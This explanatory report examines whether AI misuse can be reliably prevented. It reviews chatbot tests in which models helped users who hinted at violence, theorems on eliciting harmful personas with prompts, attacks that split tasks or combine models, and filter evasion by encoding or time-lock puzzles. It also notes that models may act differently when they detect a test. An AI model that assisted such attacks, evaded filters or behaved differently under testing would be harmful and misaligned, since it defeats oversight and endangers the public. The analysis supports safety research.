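Models also miss intent that a user reveals indirectly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a test of ten chatbots by the campaign group CCDH. The prompts hinted that the user was planning violence, for example through racist remarks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97% and Perplexity in 100%, whereas Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

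A long conversation can also hide intent. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed the 325 ChatGPT responses from GAO's test and found that only three fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced information that someone could use in an attack.

#### Whether the answer would help

FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so even a detailed and relevant answer could be wrong. Its lists of dangerous details came from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so an answer could score well by repeating DeepSeek's mistakes or score badly because it used a different but correct method.

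Earlier research found that jailbreaks often made models less capable, which would have provided some protection. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve. When Struppek and colleagues tested jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

GAO went further than the automatic tests by checking its plans against the physical world. Its investigators interviewed experts and carried out research and surveillance. Brinsa reports that they consulted a bomb squad commander and located materials and visited places that the plans suggested, but did not build anything. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, though police or bad luck might still stop the attack.

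None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned that the platforms assembled it into a plan within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. How much danger this adds depends on the attacker. It matters little for an expert who could have written the plan or for someone who could not carry it out even with instructions. The people in between gain the most, and measuring their gain would require comparing them with similar people who had only a search engine.

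## Whether reliable prevention is impossible or only unsolved

Training and filters have made the best AI services much harder to misuse, but they have not stopped every attack. Some researchers argue that they never could, and several have offered mathematical proofs. But a reliable method only has to keep failures below a stated limit, so a proof that some failure will always remain possible does not settle whether prevention can be reliable. A proof also applies to real models only if its assumptions hold for them.

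### A small harmful part and a long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture of two parts:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training lowers α, but a prompt changes the weights again. If a prompt is L times as likely under the bad part as under the good one, the weight of the bad part becomes

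α · L / (α · L + 1 − α)

Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is three times as likely under the bad part. After seven sentences, L is 3⁷, or 2,187. The odds of the bad part are then 2,187 to 999, so its weight is about 69%. The table compares this model with one whose bad part has an initial weight a thousand times smaller.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part, starting at one in 1,000 | Starting at one in a million |
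|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 68.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 5.6% |
| 14 | 99.98% | 82.7% |

The thousandfold improvement costs the attacker only about six more sentences, because the length needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

The theorem generalises this. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

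- The weight α is above zero.
- The bad part's expected score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from the bad part raises the natural logarithm of L by more than a fixed amount β, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

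(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In the example, β is about 1.1. With ε at 0.1, ten sentences are enough.

With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extended the result to models with extra protection. If the developer adds a standing instruction to behave well, the attacker needs a longer prompt, with the added length proportional to the length of the instruction. If the developer generates n answers and releases the best one, the attacker needs only log(n)/β more sentences, or about four in the example when n is 100. In a conversation, the model's own refusals strengthen the good part, so the attacker must write more in total.

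### Whether trained models fit the theorem

The paper's theorem covers only failures that come from something like a hidden character, which keeps behaving badly once a prompt has revealed it. The abstract is broader and applies the result, within the paper's framework, to any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. But the theorem would not cover a model that had a 0.1% chance of writing a harmful sentence at every point, whatever came before. At the start, this model would misbehave about as often as the model in the example, but no prompt could make it misbehave more, because it has no lasting bad part to bring out.

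The first assumption is easy to meet, because even ideal training on a reward with a penalty for drift never reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero. The second is much harder to meet, because the bad part has to stay bad after every possible prompt. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening undermines this, since it makes a refusal likely even after text that only a bad character would write. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggests that models do contain something like a bad character, but not that it would persist whatever the prompt.

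Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2. They could not extract a true bad part from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used text from the copy as prompts. As these prompts grew longer, the original model's predictions became more like the copy's. The original model's behaviour score turned negative after a few sentences, at roughly the length the fitted formula predicted. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it tested attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not willingness to help with crimes.

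In the same experiments, β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit.

They also point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. This is impractical because the prompt length needed to overcome the training grows only logarithmically as the initial weight shrinks. In the example, even a model with an initial weight of one in a billion would reach even odds after about 19 sentences, and a service that accepted only shorter prompts could not summarise a report.

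### Harm that the model cannot see

A model that never gave a harmful answer could still help someone do harm. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who split a forbidden task into permitted pieces, request each piece in a separate conversation and assemble the result themselves. Malicious software, for instance, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also use. The attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, but the model may be able to supply some of that knowledge too.

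*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how often two models, separately and together, could produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of task and flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, could write the programs but almost always refused to include a flaw. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, seldom refused but rarely produced working code. Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, they succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.

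Claude did nothing wrong in these tests, so better refusal training would not have changed the result. How much the strong model adds depends on the weak one. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the quality of both models. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2, so attackers can do more without a strong model and can also make better use of one.

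In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that whether an answer is safe usually depends on how someone uses it, which the model cannot know. A phishing email may simply ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model is never given, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails altogether. Similarly, most questions that someone developing a biological weapon would ask are about general biology. Even a model that stated only truths could help with disinformation, because true but misleading stories can persuade people more than false ones.

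Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use for safety training, and they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to a blanket rule, since some protections work best in the model and others around it.

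Developers can recover some of the missing context by looking beyond a single message. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who got remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, and only a provider that compared many conversations could have noticed the pattern. Comparing conversations helps only if the attacker sends all the requests to the same company. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that attackers can spread the pieces of a harmful task over time and across different tools and agents, and that nobody can list in advance every harmful aim a monitor should look for.

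Refusal training therefore cannot prevent all misuse, however good it becomes, unless the model also refuses a lot of ordinary work. This limit does not explain why models sometimes give instructions for serious crimes when the purpose is clear from the request.

### What filters can and cannot catch

Developers can try to close any gaps left by training with a filter that checks every prompt before the model reads it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such filter can work for every possible model, given a standard type of cryptographic assumption.

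The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to open. An attacker puts a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in text that looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot even detect that the text contains a puzzle. Developers need faster filters because one that used as much computation as the model would cost about as much to run and might itself need checking.

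The proof shows that such a model could exist, but not that any real model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but they point out that attackers have often exploited theoretical weaknesses, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They also extended the result to slower filters, but in those versions the model and the attacker cooperate using a cryptographic key.

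In another theorem, about filters that check answers, Ball and colleagues show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from safe ones, even a filter that runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies when harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They note that a filter for answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on overtly unsafe actions.

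An attacker can make an obviously harmful answer hard to recognise by asking the model to encode it. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if a model can apply any reversible code and the user's choice of code is hidden from the filter, the filter cannot determine from an answer's text alone whether it is harmful. Any harmless-looking text could be an encoded harmful answer, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything. The proof does not cover filters that also read the request or the model's reasoning, because they have more information.

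Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about such filters on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can read any program and determine how it will behave. A request that contains a program can therefore defeat a filter that tries to predict what the program will do. They concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove.

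Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot lie entirely outside the model, because judging a request can take as much ability as carrying it out. A model that answers a disguised request has to decode it first, so it is better able than a small filter to recognise the harm. This supports safety training but does not show that it will succeed. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 could decode disguised requests and still answered many of them.

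### What a clean test record proves

Even if a developer had built a model that was safe enough, it would be hard to demonstrate this by testing, because n independent trials without a failure only limit the failure rate to about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. The table applies the rule to a service that answers a billion requests a day.

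| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testing cannot rule out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. A single failure weakens the result, raising the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The service would receive three billion requests in three days, so checking the answers would be harder than collecting them. FAR.AI's automatic graders wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful. At that rate, they would raise 69 million false alarms in three billion trials, and people would have to review them all before anyone could conclude that none of the answers was harmful.

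The rule also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the calculation above, the record gives only 63% confidence in that figure, and 95% confidence that the car fails less than three times per million miles. These estimates would no longer hold if human drivers began to behave more aggressively around such cars.

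Attackers look for inputs that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

Testing each safeguard separately could reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that a harmful answer has to get past two safeguards that fail independently. About 95,000 trials of each without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about one in 31,600. Multiplying the two limits gives a combined rate of at most about one in a billion, with at least 90% confidence. This takes fewer than 200,000 trials instead of three billion, but it works only if the safeguards fail independently. Karne found that models and filters tend to miss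 the same requests, in which case multiplying the rates would underestimate the risk.

The 3/n rule limits what a developer can show by observing a model's answers, not how safe the model can be. A developer who understood why a model refuses might justify much stronger confidence from fewer tests, as engineers do with bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

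### Cost and tolerable failure

The theorems about prompts and filters show that certain attacks exist. They leave out how much money an attacker would spend and the risk of losing an account. FAR.AI found large differences between models in the cost of a reliable jailbreak, and those differences matter in practice even if every model can be broken in principle.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives the length of the prompt, which is short, but not how much work it takes to find one. Their proof draws the prompt from the model's bad part, which a real attacker can't access directly. The attacker can use a stand-in, as the researchers did with Llama 2. The theorem doesn't establish how well a stand-in works against a current commercial model, so that has to be tested experimentally.

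Human institutions also work without perfect prevention. Pharmacists sometimes accept forged prescriptions and bank staff sometimes approve fraudulent loans, but people still think pharmacies and banks can be run safely. These institutions keep records, limit what one employee can do and investigate losses. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this approach for language models, noting that computer security often uses access controls and monitoring to manage the risk from problems that have no complete solution.

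The comparison is limited because one pharmacist's dishonesty does not make others dishonest, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A prompt that works once may therefore work on millions of copies. Institutions also tolerate failures because most of the losses are small enough to recover from, such as fraud that a bank has set aside money to cover, but no such reserve could make up for a deliberately caused pandemic.

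### Guarantees by design

Some researchers want to replace testing with proof. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a proof that others can audit

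For a robot arm in a factory, the specification might require that the arm never touches a person. The world model would describe the arm's speed, its braking distance and how fast people walk. The verifier would then have to prove that no permitted command leads to contact, including commands that no tester would have tried. When a full proof cannot be achieved, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

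This is much harder for a chatbot. Nobody has a formula that separates instructions for a serious crime from all other text, although nearly everyone can recognise such instructions. A world model would also have to predict what readers will do with an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are difficult to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or learning them from data.

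*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, identifies writing the specification as a main bottleneck. When language models translate rules from ordinary language into formal logic, the result is usually well formed but often has the wrong meaning. A system can then pass verification against a rule that nobody intended. The survey found that monitoring an agent while it runs was the only one of these approaches that developers had put into practical use. Such monitoring offers guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete its task safely.

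The world model can be wrong too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on robots and other agents in the physical world, points out that a correctly verified program can still act unsafely if a sensor reports the wrong state or an action has an unexpected effect. In the factory example, the proof would not protect a worker whom the camera failed to detect.

#### From safe AI to proven software

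The largest public effort in this field, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the agency cancelled the programme's own machine-learning development because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely,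 so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

The programme now pays teams to build security software with the help of AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the software's main security properties must have proofs that a computer can check, and a separate team attacks each finished system. There is good evidence that this kind of proof works. In an earlier American military programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

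The proofs now cover software that AI helps to write, not the AI itself. They cannot stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, but they could reduce the damage an agent does. The agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 would have found it harder if those companies' systems had no exploitable flaws.

#### A predictor without goals

Bengio is pursuing a different design at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that a statement is true, without pursuing goals of its own. During training, its developers would never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world. Most of its training data would present claims as things people said, not as facts, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them.

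Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument that such a system is unlikely to be dangerous. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the risk of the same harmful plan. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

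R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem does not provide real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful outcomes. They support both points with argument and further mathematics, not with measurements from a working system. They also leave some of the engineering unfinished, including the method for converting ordinary text into the required form.

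The theorem covers only harm that arises from hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, prompts designed to mislead it, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of it. Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem would not rule out most of the failures that jailbreaks and prompt injection cause.

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Ball and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this plan. Their theorems suggest that some harmful prompts will get past a guardrail that is weaker than the system it checks. If the guardrail is equally capable, the researchers see little reason to use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that a system that only makes predictions cannot replace one that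 carries out tasks. Nobody has yet been able to test this on a finished product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working versions in 2027.
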